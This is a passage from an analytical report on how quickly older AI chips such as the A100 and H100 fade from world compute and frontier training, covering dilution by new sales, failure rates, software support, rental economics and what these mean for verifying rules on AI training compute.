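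| Old stock | Share in late 2025 | *g* = 3.3 | *g* = 2.5 | *g* = 2.0 | *g* = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ampere | 1.8% | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Hopper | 25.7% | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4.7 | 8.0 |
| Every chip sold so far | 100% | 3.9 | 5.0 | 6.6 | 11.4 |

The bottom row applies to a rule that requires secure metering. Chips without that feature are still on sale, so the total time would be the years shown plus the time needed to design new chips and switch production to them.

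Retiring old chips makes their share fall faster, especially when growth is slow. For illustration, if owners retire 10% of their remaining Hopper chips each year, the time for Hopper's share to reach 1% falls from 3.5 years to 3.2 at *g* = 2.5, and from 8 years to about 6.4 at *g* = 1.5. Epoch AI calls the effect of depreciation on total compute negligible because the total grows so much faster than chips wear out. If growth were slow, the effect would no longer be negligible, and forecasts would need good figures for how long chips last.

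With *r* = 0, Hopper's 4.65 million H100e are all still running on the day their share reaches 1%.

### How fast the total is growing

The result therefore depends on *g*, which Epoch AI has estimated more than once. In January 2026, it estimated that the compute sold each quarter had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. In October 2026, it reported growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after roughly sixfold growth in 2023. The two results are compatible because the 3.3-fold average includes the surge of 2023, when ChatGPT's success set off a rush for Nvidia's new H100. Assuming another such surge would be a poor basis for a forecast.

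*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) supports the lower number. In its dataset of more than 500 systems, the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months, which is also about 2.5-fold a year. This is only a rough check, since the performance of the largest machines could grow faster or slower than that of the world's stock.

Both of Epoch AI's growth rates describe sales, whereas *g* in the formula is the growth of everything sold so far. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock's growth rate converges to that of sales, but after a surge this takes time. Calculating the stock's growth directly from the January table gives about 3.6-fold for 2024, counting only Nvidia and Google, the two makers the table covers in both years.

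The table's 2025 figures lack Nvidia's last two months. Epoch AI later estimated spending for the whole fourth quarter at $15.5 billion on GB200s and $32 billion on GB300s. At the table's prices of $37,000 and $43,000, that spending would buy about 1.16 million GPUs, of which the table includes 0.28 million. Adding the rest would raise the world total to about 20.3 million H100e, three times the total a year earlier, and lower Hopper's share to 23% and Ampere's to 1.6%.

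The decline has continued since. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The table lists 12.6 million H100e for mid-2025, so the stock a year later would be about 33 million, with Ampere making up about 1% and Hopper about 14%. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped 2 million H100e of TPUs for Google, six times the compute of all the Ampere chips in the table.

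A change in trade policy can add to the stock of an old generation of chips after its successor has taken over. Hopper's share is 14% if we assume that its sales had ended, as they nearly had by late 2025, when quarterly spending on the H100 and H200 was down to $0.6 billion from a peak of $23 billion. But a US rule of January 2026 reopened exports of the H200 to China. Epoch AI cites press reports that these sales could reach a million chips, and that Nvidia had about 700,000 H200s in stock at the start of the year. A million more chips would raise Hopper's share to about 17%.

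### What a slowdown would do

Epoch AI sees some signs that growth slowed further between 2024 and 2026, but they are not statistically significant. They may reflect a lull between product generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded revenue from its new Rubin chips in the quarter that ended in July 2026.

There are also economic reasons to expect slower growth. Annual capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion, according to Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis, so a faster build-out would require dramatic changes in the economy. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* cites a finding that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026. Beyond that point they have to borrow, raise money from investors or draw on reserves. Physical supply also limits growth. In late 2025 the tightest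 limit on production was perhaps high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Most of it comes from three companies, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*.

From 2023 to 2025, the performance that an average dollar bought grew by about 49% a year. If that trend continued while world spending on AI chips stayed flat, annual sales of compute would still grow about 1.5-fold a year. The *g* = 1.5 column therefore shows roughly what would happen if chip budgets levelled off at their present high level.

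Starting from mid-2026, with Hopper at 14% and no retirements, three cases show the range:

- Sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year. Hopper reaches 1% in about three years.
- Spending levels off, and sales grow 1.5-fold a year. Hopper reaches 1% in about five years. This is quicker than the formula would suggest with a constant *g* of 1.5, because the stock at first grows faster than sales do.
- The amount of compute sold each year stays flat, at about 20 million H100e. Hopper reaches 5% in three years but needs more than 20 to reach 1%.

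The old chips' share of the stock falls exponentially only as long as new sales keep growing exponentially. If sales stay constant, each year's additions are a smaller fraction of the stock than the year before, so the share falls more and more slowly. The old chips would then wear out long before dilution made them negligible.

### More chips and better chips

World compute grows because makers sell more chips and because new chips are faster. Higher sales alone would reduce an A100's share of the total but leave it as good as anything on the market. Better chips also make it a worse use of power and floor space.

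Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, measured the second factor. They fitted an exponential trend to each specification of 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from the mid-2000s to 2025. Peak 16-bit performance doubled every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62% a year. For the fastest GPU of each year alone, the doubling time was 1.32 years. Memory size and memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip can move data between its memory and its processor) grew much more slowly, both doubling every 3.3 to 3.4 years, or about 23% a year.

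If performance per chip grows 1.62-fold a year and the total performance sold grows 2.5-fold, the number of chips sold must grow about 1.54-fold. Faster chips and higher unit sales would then each account for about half of the growth.

That split is approximate. The study gives every GPU model the same weight, regardless of how many Nvidia sold. Its trend also includes a one-time jump of roughly tenfold, which came when Nvidia added 16-bit hardware in 2016 and Tensor Cores, circuits specialised for the matrix arithmetic of AI, in 2017. According to Epoch AI, another source of past gains has nearly run out, because makers have cut the numbers in AI calculations from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little room to go lower. Del Sozzo and colleagues count a Blackwell GPU as one chip although it contains two large pieces of silicon, so part of its apparent improvement comes from the extra silicon.

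The sales estimates show a much less even split between more chips and faster chips from year to year. With the fourth-quarter correction for Blackwell, makers sold only about 18% more chips in 2025 than in 2024, but the average chip was a little more than twice as fast, so nearly all of that year's growth came from the switch to Blackwell. Performance per dollar also improved unevenly, by 6% a year from 2023 to mid-2024 and then by roughly doubling each year. The old stock's share therefore falls in bursts, when a new generation reaches volume production. A verifier who extrapolates from a burst will overestimate how fast the old stock fades, and one who extrapolates from a lull will underestimate it.

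### How the choice of measure changes the answer

The H100e measures a chip's theoretical arithmetic speed, but other properties can matter more. When a model generates text, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from its memory than calculating. Epoch AI therefore also tracks total memory bandwidth, and estimates that the chips shipped since 2022 can together move 70 million terabytes a second, with a 90% interval of 68 to 75 million.

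Nvidia rates the memory bandwidth of the 80 GB A100 for large servers at about 2 terabytes a second. At that rate, the 1.02 million A100s and A800s provide about 2.1 million terabytes a second, or 3.0% of the total, compared with 1.8% of total arithmetic throughput. So the Ampere stock is about 1.7 times as important for running models as its H100e figure indicates.

The gap is far larger for the H20. To comply with US export rules, Nvidia cut this chip's arithmetic speed to 15% of an H100's but kept its memory fast, at about 4 terabytes a second. The 1.5 million H20s in the table make up 1.2% of the world's H100e and 8% to 9% of the world's memory bandwidth.

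A bandwidth share also falls more slowly. Combining the growth in the number of chips (1.54-fold) with the growth in bandwidth per chip (1.23-fold) gives a *g* of about 1.9. An inspector who has to visit machines and check serial numbers cares about neither arithmetic nor bandwidth, only about how many chips there are, and for that purpose *g* is just 1.54. With sales growing 2.5-fold a year in H100e and no retirements, the Ampere stock gives three quite different answers:

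| Measure | Ampere share in late 2025 | *g* | Years to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (H100e) | 1.8% | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.0% | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Number of chips | 4.9% | 1.54 | 3.7 |

These three times are projected from long-run trends, and counting the Ampere chips sold before 2022 would lengthen all of them, so their order is more reliable than the numbers.

Some alternative measures favour old chips, but Epoch AI's index of how well hardware runs AI agents favours new ones. The index accounts for memory and the connections between chips as well as arithmetic. By this index, the world's capacity grew 4.6-fold in the year in which 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. Newer systems are evidently much better at running agents than their arithmetic alone implies, so older chips' share of capacity falls faster by this index than in H100e.

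The share of old chips also depends on whose stock they are compared with. The shares so far use the whole world's stock, but a verifier may be dealing with one country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* puts 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China. The A800, H800 and H20, which Nvidia designed for China, come to 0.38 million H100e, or 2% of the world total. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers brought another 0.66 million H100e into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. China's total would then be about 2 million H100e, and the three export models would make up nearly a fifth of it.

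How fast old chips' share of compute falls within a country depends on what new chips that country can buy or make. A government or company with no access to new chips has a *g* close to 1, and its old chips remain nearly all of its compute however fast data centres multiply elsewhere.

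## How long a chip stays in use for frontier training

A chip's share of world compute only indirectly shows whether developers still train their largest models on it. Epoch AI measured this more directly by calculating a "frontier lifespan" for each chip design, the time from its release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A frontier model here is one that was among the ten largest by training compute when it was published.

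### Epoch AI's lifespan study

Epoch AI combined its databases of notable AI models and AI hardware, leaving out consumer graphics cards, which it considers less relevant to future frontier runs. Developers had trained at least one frontier model on fourteen of the designs. Epoch AI then excluded designs used to train a frontier model in the past seven months, because developers might still be using them, which left twelve. It chose seven months because, among chips from Nvidia's V100 onwards, 95% of the gaps between successive frontier models on the same design were seven months or shorter.

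| Chip designs | Models counted | Number of designs | Median lifespan (years) | Range (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 and newer | Frontier | 5 | 3.9 | 2.3–4.5 |
| Older than the V100 | Frontier | 7 | 2.6 | 0.6–3.7 |
| All | Frontier | 12 | 2.7 | 0.6–4.5 |
| V100 and newer | All notable | 9 | 2.1 | 0.3–6.5 |

The 3.9-year median is the most relevant today. Designs from the V100 onwards trained an average of 9.3 frontier models each, against 2.1 for earlier ones, as developers settled on a few standard chips for large-scale training. But that median covers only five designs. The sample size is also unclear, because Epoch AI gives it as 149 frontier models in one place and 88 in another. The averages per design imply a total between 60 and 80, which is closer to 88.

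The median is probably too low because it leaves out two of the newer designs, which were still in use. If both stay in use for more than 3.9 years, the median for all seven will be between 3.9 and 4.5 years.

Missing data could also make the measured lifespans too short. Epoch AI could not identify the hardware behind 24 of the 88 models, but it determined that 15 of them would not affect the result. The other nine could lengthen, but not shorten, the lifespan of a design already in the sample. This problem may grow, since Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, note that Epoch AI has training hardware data for only 38% of the closed models in its database. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic discloses which chips trained which model. A smaller error makes the measured lifespans too long, because developers often publish a model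 weeks or months after they finish training it.

### When a generation loses its majority

Epoch AI found that older Nvidia chip generations fall below half of Nvidia's total compute after about four years, but this finding is based on only two cases. Volta first appeared in the data in early 2017 and fell below half in the third quarter of 2021, four and a half years later. Ampere first appeared in spring 2020 and fell below half in the first quarter of 2024, a little under four years later.

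In both cases, the older generation lost its majority about a year after its successor appeared, so most of the four years was spent waiting for Nvidia's next generation. Hopper followed the same pattern but lost its majority after three years, because Blackwell went on sale sooner, around the end of 2024. The four-year figure would be a poor guide if Nvidia changed how often it releases new generations.

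### Petrie and Aarne's estimate

Petrie and Aarne examined how soon chips with new verification hardware could replace chips without it in frontier AI development. Their proposal adds a processor that checks the chip's work against agreed rules, inside an enclosure that protects it from tampering. They count the time from when a chip manufacturer begins active work on the feature.

Petrie and Aarne first allow one to four years for manufacturers to build it into all leading chip designs, which they call a rough estimate. Nvidia doesn't publish its design schedules, but some sources suggest a major change takes three years from design to rollout. They then allow 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new generation launches for the old one to stop being useful at the frontier. The total is 3.7 to 7.9 years.

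For the second step, they cite Epoch AI's data on the stock of Nvidia chips, but 2.7 and 3.9 years match two medians from the lifespan study, one for all designs and one for the V100 and its successors. A range between two medians leaves out the variation among individual chips, and the newer designs alone ranged from 2.3 to 4.5 years.

The estimates also start from different dates. Epoch AI counts from the old chip's release, whereas Petrie and Aarne count from the launch of its replacement, when part of the old chip's lifespan has already passed. Suppose a manufacturer takes *D* years to launch a chip with the feature, its last design without the feature came out *c* years before that launch, and a design stays in frontier use for *L* years after release. Frontier use of the old design then ends *D* + *L* − *c* years after the manufacturer starts work on the new chip.

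Nvidia has recently released a new generation about every two years. With *c* = 2, and Petrie and Aarne's figures for *D* and *L*, the total is 1.7 to 5.9 years. If the manufacturer releases an updated version of the old generation halfway between generations, *c* is 1 and the total is 2.7 to 6.9 years. The original 3.7 to 7.9 years would be right if the last chip without the feature came out at the same time as the first chip with it.

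The true figure could be longer. The calculation starts from when a manufacturer begins work, so it excludes any years that governments spend agreeing on what the chip must do. New chips can also reach data centres late. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), overheating racks reportedly delayed many installations of Nvidia's GB200 by months in early 2025. The calculation also assumes that every manufacturer adopts the feature and stops releasing designs without it.

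Slower growth in total compute could also delay displacement. At the 2.3-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found for Nvidia's stock, the total grows about 26-fold in 3.9 years. At 1.5-fold growth, the same increase takes eight years. If dilution alone determined when chips left the frontier, this slower rate would stretch the 2.7 to 3.9 years to roughly 5.5 to 8, and Petrie and Aarne's total to between 6.5 and 12 years. These estimates are probably too long, because newer chips would still do more work for the same power and floor space, giving developers reasons to move their largest runs even if the world's stock grew slowly.

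### Why the largest runs move to new chips

In a conventional large training run, the chips exchange results before each new step, so the slowest ones hold up the rest. *Understanding Stragglers in Large Model Training Using What-if Analysis* (2025) examined records of real training jobs and simulated how fast each would have run without slow workers (stragglers). Stragglers had slowed 42.5% of the jobs by at least 10%. Adding A100s to a cluster of H100s would cause the same problem at every step unless the developer gave the A100s less work.

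Software can divide training work unequally among GPUs of different generations. *Zorse* (Guo, 2025) describes a system that does this by splitting a model into stages of different sizes, and reports that it significantly outperforms earlier systems on mixed clusters. The system is designed for organisations that cannot get enough identical GPUs. A frontier developer that can buy a uniform cluster does not have to balance different speeds, memory sizes and network links.

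Using only old chips avoids the mismatch but requires more of them. Petrie and Aarne describe how Meta trained the largest version of Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. The run suffered 466 interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours, and Meta traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware problems. Because A100s are less than a third as fast, finishing in the same time would take about 51,000 of them. If interruptions rose in proportion to the number of chips, the run would stop about once an hour. Using more chips also means moving more data between them.

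Newer systems have better links for that traffic. NVLink joins 72 GPUs in a Blackwell rack, compared with eight in a standard Hopper server. Training on slower links is still possible, though. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model in 56 days on 2,048 H800s, which have about half the NVLink bandwidth of H100s. DeepSeek compensated for the slower links partly by overlapping communication with computation.

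Memory limits some older chips more than others. The 405 billion parameters of the largest Llama 3 model take up 810 GB at 16 bits each. Storing them requires at least 11 chips with 80 GB of memory or 26 with 32 GB, and training needs memory for much more than the parameters. The 80 GB A100 has as much memory as an H800.

A developer could instead accept a slower run, but Epoch AI calculates that frontier runs longer than about nine months don't pay. A developer who waits and starts later can use better algorithms and cheaper hardware, and may reach a better result by the same date. Epoch AI puts algorithmic progress at 3-fold a year and the improvement in hardware performance per dollar at 1.35-fold. Together these make each dollar of training about 4.05 times as productive each year. For a fixed finishing date, the value of a run of *d* years is then proportional to:

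*d* ÷ 4.05ᵈ

This peaks at *d* = 1 ÷ ln(4.05) years, or 8.6 months, which is also Epoch AI's central estimate. Epoch AI's 90% interval is 6.1 to 14.2 months.

A three-month run on H100s would take more than nine months on the same number of A100s. The length of frontier runs has also grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and on that trend it will reach the limit around 2027. After that, developers who want to keep increasing training compute at the same pace will need to increase chip speed or the number of chips faster, which would push old designs out sooner. The limit is purely economic, so a government that wanted one forbidden model, and would accept one worse than its rivals have, could let the run continue for longer.

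### Where the older chips go

Frontier developers keep older chips after buying new ones. OpenAI reportedly rents most of its compute on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI's chips stay in its fleet for several years and that each year's additions follow Nvidia's sales. On those assumptions, OpenAI had about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwell chips at the end of 2025, and Hopper supplied about 37% of its H100e. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis with 200,000 Hopper GPUs and 30,000 Blackwell GPUs. The H100 reached the median lifespan of 3.9 years at around that time, counting from its first shipments. The lease doesn't prove that the H100 will have a longer frontier lifespan than the median, since Anthropic could use the site for work other than frontier training.

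Final training runs are a small part of what these companies do. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five frontier developers used for research, training and inference in December 2025:

| Developer | Median estimate (million H100e) | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 |
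| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million then operating worldwide. OpenAI split its 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D. In 2024, most of its R&D compute went to experiments, not to the final training of models it released. If that was still true in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of OpenAI's compute. A chip no longer suitable for those runs can therefore still be used for most of a frontier company's computing.

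The other 62% of operating compute belongs to a much wider group of users. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) says its likely uses include work by smaller language-model developers, inference with openly available models, recommender systems for social media feeds, and AI for biology and robotics.

Academic researchers keep using old chips for an especially long time. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* counts mentions of chips in AI papers. Its 2026 figures combine actual counts to 1 June with a projection for the rest of the year. The A100 appears 15,327 times, up 0.4% on 2025. Mentions of the H100 and H200 more than doubled to 9,823, while those of the V100 fell by 34%. Six years after its launch, the A100 accounts for nearly a third of chip mentions in the index, although the Ampere generation it belongs to provides only about 1% of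 the world's compute.

These counts measure how many papers mention a chip, not how much computing the researchers did on it. A small fine-tuning experiment, which gives a finished model a little extra training, counts the same as a large run. The index misses most work at frontier companies, which publish less of their best research. It also misses papers by researchers who rent a model online without knowing what hardware it runs on. Still, the index suggests that chips fade from research years later than from frontier training, and that the V100's use in research is now well into decline.

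Chips can stay in use even longer for commercial inference. Fortune reported Alpine Macro's claim that Google still runs seven- to eight-year-old TPUs at full utilisation.

### Generating data for reinforcement learning

Older chips can also contribute directly to training a frontier model through reinforcement learning, a stage that usually follows the initial training on text. The model attempts many tasks, software scores the attempts, and the developer updates the model to make successful behaviour more likely. Producing the attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary text generation, so memory bandwidth usually limits its speed. The speed of updating the model depends mainly on how fast the chips do arithmetic. In newer, asynchronous systems, the two jobs run at the same time on separate groups of chips, which can be of different types.

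*AReaL-Hex* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested this division with the H800, which is strong in arithmetic, and the H20, which is strong in memory bandwidth. Generating rollouts cost 2.72 times as much on the H800 as on the H20, while training cost 3.12 times as much on the H20 as on the H800. Five H20s could not match one H800 in training, though their combined arithmetic speed was equal on paper. The researchers then compared three clusters of about equal cost: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and 24 of each. The mixed cluster finished 1.49 to 2.67 times as fast as the others.

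The H20 is a recent chip, and few old chips have memory as fast. An A100 has about a third of an H800's arithmetic speed and 60% of its memory bandwidth, so it is relatively better at generation than at training, though the difference is much smaller than for the H20.

*Reshaping Rollout Workloads for Asynchronous RL Post-Training on Heterogeneous Accelerators* (Li, Nie and colleagues, 2026) is a better guide to the A100's prospects. It describes generating rollouts on a mixture of H800s and two weaker chips, the BI-V150 and the A910X. The A910X nearly matches the A100 in 16-bit arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth. At the study's hourly costs, a dollar buys about the same amount of arithmetic on all three chips, but 1.7 times as much memory bandwidth on the A910X as on the H800, and 2.2 times as much on the BI-V150.

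Li and colleagues' software runs large batches of short texts on cheaper chips and moves the longest texts to chips with more bandwidth. On mixed clusters, it generated up to 48% more text per second than the best alternative. Li and colleagues expect companies to keep using such mixtures, because older devices remain productive as newer ones are added. Both experiments used small models (up to 14 billion parameters in Yan and colleagues' case), so they show that the method works, but not that frontier developers use it on old chips.

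### Which of these uses are relevant to the frontier

Epoch AI counts a chip as in frontier use only while known frontier models are trained on it. This definition suits a rule about the initial training of the largest models, but it is too narrow for rules that cover everything that goes into a model.

Generating rollouts has the strongest case for being counted as training, because it is part of making the model. A threshold on total training compute would have to include it, or developers could stay below the limit by moving more of their training into reinforcement learning. A prover could also easily leave it out of a declaration by updating its model on new, attested chips and generating the rollouts elsewhere on old ones. The attested chips could sign accurate records of the code and data they used, but those records would not show how much compute went into producing the data.

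A verifier can ignore small experiments on old chips if the rule limits only the size of a training run, because those experiments are legal. But if the rule restricts research into certain training methods, the verifier is looking for experiments on those methods, and many of them would fit on hardware far too slow for a final run.

Serving customers is the use with the weakest case for counting as frontier training. It can free newer chips for training, but so can anything else that saves a developer money or electricity, and by that standard almost every chip would be relevant to the frontier. But a chip does nearly the same work when it serves a chatbot as when it generates rollouts. If a prover says that its old chips only answer customers' questions, the verifier needs evidence from outside those chips, such as customer records or network traffic, that the text isn't going into training.

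## Failure, retirement and the rental market for old chips

Frontier developers stop training their largest models on a chip design about four years after its release, but the chips remain in use elsewhere. How long depends on physical failure, the manufacturer's software support and whether the chips still earn more than they cost to run. Depreciation, which ends when the owner's accounts value the chip at zero, gets the most public attention. These four endpoints come at different times, and only physical failure leaves a chip unable to train a model.

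### Interruptions and permanent losses

Most published figures on GPU failure count interruptions to training runs. One fault can stop a whole run until software restarts it from a saved copy of the model, but the faulty GPU may work again after a reset or repair.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 466 interruptions in 54 days of Meta's run on 16,384 H100s. Meta had planned 47 of them. Of the other 419, the paper attributes 148 to a "faulty GPU", 72 to the GPUs' high-bandwidth memory and 48 to other GPU problems. These 268 GPU-related interruptions make up 64% of the unexpected ones. The paper's text gives 58.7%, but that figure depends on a percentage for faulty GPUs that doesn't match the count beside it. The listed percentages also add up to less than 100, although the counts do add up to 419.

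If each of those 268 interruptions had destroyed a GPU, the yearly loss would be:

268 ÷ 16,384 × 365 ÷ 54 = 11%

A later Meta job suggests that this is far too high. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs with 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. The Llama 3 run had about 3.8 unexpected interruptions by the same measure, assuming eight GPUs per server. Faults in the GPUs' computing circuits were once the top cause, but they fell to 7.4% of interruptions after Meta's engineers addressed specific failure modes and isolated malfunctioning GPUs more aggressively. The same calculation, counting faults in GPU memory, computing circuits and cooling contact, gives 3.3% a year instead of 11%. Both runs used GPUs with the same type of memory, so much of the improvement probably came from better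 management rather than tougher chips.

One bad machine can also cause many interruptions. Meta traced 37 stoppages caused by numerical errors to seven servers. Rebooting the server usually cleared faults in the Linux kernel.

Other operators' figures need the same care. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 GPUs, and warns that a machine's removal from a job doesn't prove a hardware defect. Operators also remove machines because they have become slow, or as a precaution. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience of hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month. Many of those failures required a repair by the vendor, which takes a machine out of use only temporarily. If every failure were permanent, an operator would lose between a fifth and nearly half of its hardware within a year.

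### How many GPUs die each year

The number of GPUs that operators replace is a better measure. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) reports this number for Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois. Delta's 448 A100s produced 14,821 critical errors in 895 days, but operators replaced only four of the GPUs, about 0.4% a year, all because they would not start. Among 608 H100s, operators replaced two in 146 days, about 0.8% a year, both for memory faults.

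With so few replacements, chance has a large effect. The 95% interval is roughly 0.1% to 0.9% for the A100s and 0.1% to 3% for the H100s, so Delta's record does not show that the newer chip is less durable. Chips at a busy AI company may also need replacing more often than Delta's. Cui and colleagues found that the A100s were in use only about half the time, and the counts leave out the machine's testing period, when the operators removed faulty hardware.

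Titan, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory that ran from 2012 to 2019, has a longer and worse record. *A Spatially Correlated Competing Risks Time-to-Event Model for Supercomputer GPU Failure Data* (Min, Hong and colleagues, 2023) analyses 19,319 of its GPUs, all installed before 2016. Of these, 4,220 (22%) had one of two serious failures: a memory error that the GPU could detect but not correct, or a lost connection to the CPU. Earlier research had linked both to failing resistors on the GPU boards, and both often led to replacement. A loss of 22% over seven years is equivalent to about 3.5% of the remaining GPUs failing each year. The true rate was higher, because many of the GPUs were in the machine for less than seven years.

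Titan had room for 19,200 GPUs, with 96 in each of its 200 cabinets, but more than 30,000 served in it. The operators must therefore have removed at least 10,800 while Titan was running, or about 8% a year. The number removed is more than twice the number of failures recorded in the older batch. A known defect can apparently lead an operator to retire many GPUs that have not yet failed.

Titan's failures also came late. Lost connections were most common about three and a half years into service, and memory errors peaked around the same age and again later. Delta's A100 record covers less than two and a half years, so a similar rise could come after it ends.

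Cooling also affects how long GPUs last. *SSH-Net* (2026), which uses the same Titan data, finds that GPUs at the top of a cabinet survived less well than those at the bottom. The software engineer Goedecke explains in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years* that cold air entered from below. He notes that over 95% of GPUs in the bottom section of the cabinets survived three years. Six-year survival there ranged from just over 60% to more than 90%, depending on the GPU's exact position.

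Goedecke was answering a popular claim that AI GPUs last "three years at the most" under heavy use. He traced it to an anonymous investor's Twitter post quoting an unnamed Google architect, who gave an opinion but no failure data. Goedecke counters with a February 2026 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, that the company had never retired an A100 server. He concedes that AWS might have been replacing broken A100s from a stock of spares. He also cites an online comment about a university cluster that lost less than 20% of its GPUs in six years, which is under 4% a year.

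| Evidence | Event counted | Yearly rate |
|---|---|---|
| Cui and colleagues: A100s in Delta | Replacement | 0.4% |
| Cui and colleagues: H100s in Delta | Replacement | 0.8% |
| Min and colleagues: older GPUs in Titan | Serious failure, often followed by replacement | At least 3.5% |
| Salpekar and colleagues: Meta, about 32,000 GPUs | GPU fault that interrupted training | 3.3% |
| *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*: Meta, 16,384 H100s | GPU fault that interrupted training | 11% |

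A permanent loss of 1% to 4% a year fits this evidence best. After five years, about 95% of a generation still works at the 1% rate, and about 82% at the 4% rate. The 10% retirement rate used as an example in the dilution formula is therefore high for failure alone. A verifier can also check a prover's claims against these rates. If a company reported that a tenth of its A100s had been destroyed in a year, that would be far more than Delta's record supports, and the company would need to produce the dead chips or explain what went wrong.

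### When software support ends

Nvidia dropped support for Volta and the two preceding data-centre generations, Pascal and Maxwell, in CUDA 13.0, released in August 2025. By then, Volta chips had been on the market for eight years, Pascal for nine and Maxwell for eleven. If Nvidia treats Ampere the same way, support for the A100 will end between 2028 and 2031.

A V100 will still work after that date. Its owner can keep using CUDA 12 and the older drivers, along with any AI software built for them, but loses new features and, eventually, compatibility with new releases of popular AI software. This is a serious problem for a commercial cloud, because customers expect current software and security fixes. But a developer with its own engineers can freeze a working set of programs and train with it for years.

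The end of support may matter more for attestation. Nvidia would have to sign any new firmware that made old chips attest, and it is less likely to write and sign such an update for a product it no longer maintains. A verifier that wants one for the A100 would probably have a better chance of getting it by asking before support ends.

Cloud companies withdraw old GPUs on a similar timetable. In 2023, Microsoft retired Azure's NCv2 machines, which used Nvidia's P100, a Pascal chip from 2016. It retired the NCv3 machines, which used V100s, in September 2025. Customers can no longer rent a retired chip from that service, but they can't tell from the retirement notice whether the company scrapped its chips, sold them or moved them to internal work.

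### When an owner switches off a working chip

An owner should switch a GPU off once its rent no longer covers the costs that switching it off would save, mainly power, cooling, space and maintenance. The purchase price doesn't matter here, because the owner has already paid it. In a data centre with no spare power, even a chip that covers these costs may have to be replaced by a newer one that would earn more from the same supply.

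The table compares two generations on both points. The rents are the data company Silicon Data's figures for December 2025, as reported in Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*. The last three rows are calculated from the others.

| | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|
| Rated power | 400 W | 700 W |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion operations a second) | 312 | 989 |
| Rent per hour | $1.35 | $2.10 |
| Energy per operation (trillionths of a joule) | 1.28 | 0.71 |
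| Hourly rent per kilowatt of rated power | $3.38 | $3.00 |
| Rent per 10¹⁸ operations at peak speed | $1.20 | $0.59 |

The A100 uses 1.8 times as much energy per operation as the H100, but electricity is still a small part of the A100's rent. If the rest of the server and the cooling double the power each GPU needs, and a kilowatt-hour costs 10 cents, electricity costs 8 cents an hour for an A100 and 14 cents for an H100. Space, staff and repairs add to this, but even if they brought the A100's running costs to 40 cents an hour, its rent could fall by 70% before the owner would save money by switching it off.

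On the second test, the A100 did slightly better than the H100 at those prices. Renters paid twice as much per operation for the A100, presumably because many of them cared about something other than peak arithmetic, such as memory, existing software or getting a GPU at all. A data centre short of power would have gained nothing by replacing A100s with H100s, even if the H100s had been free.

Replacement with a much newer chip is a closer contest. Let *R* be a chip's hourly rent and *P* its power, and let *K* be the purchase price of the new chip spread over each hour of its expected life. Ignoring costs that rise in proportion to power, replacement pays when:

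(*R*new − *K*) ÷ *P*new > *R*old ÷ *P*old

A new GPU that draws 1,000 W uses as much power as two and a half A100s, which together rented for $3.38 an hour in December 2025. If the new GPU costs $37,000, the price Epoch AI uses for a GPU in a GB200 system, and runs for five years, *K*, its purchase price per hour, is 84 cents. It must rent for more than $4.22 an hour to justify replacing the A100s. The real threshold is higher because the owner must also pay for new servers, interest and possibly liquid cooling.

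Goedecke's example of this kind of retirement is Titan, which Oak Ridge shut down in 2019. The machine could have kept running, but the laboratory got more from spending its money and effort on newer hardware.

A party that wants to break a training rule would compare the cost of the old chips with the value of the forbidden model, not with the rent of a newer chip that it may be unable to get. A run of 10²⁵ FLOP at 40% of peak speed, with the same doubling of power for servers and cooling, uses about 18 gigawatt-hours on A100s and 10 on H100s. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the extra electricity costs about $0.8 million. An efficiency gap of that size can lead a commercial data centre to retire a chip, but it would hardly deter a government or a large company.

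### The dispute over useful life

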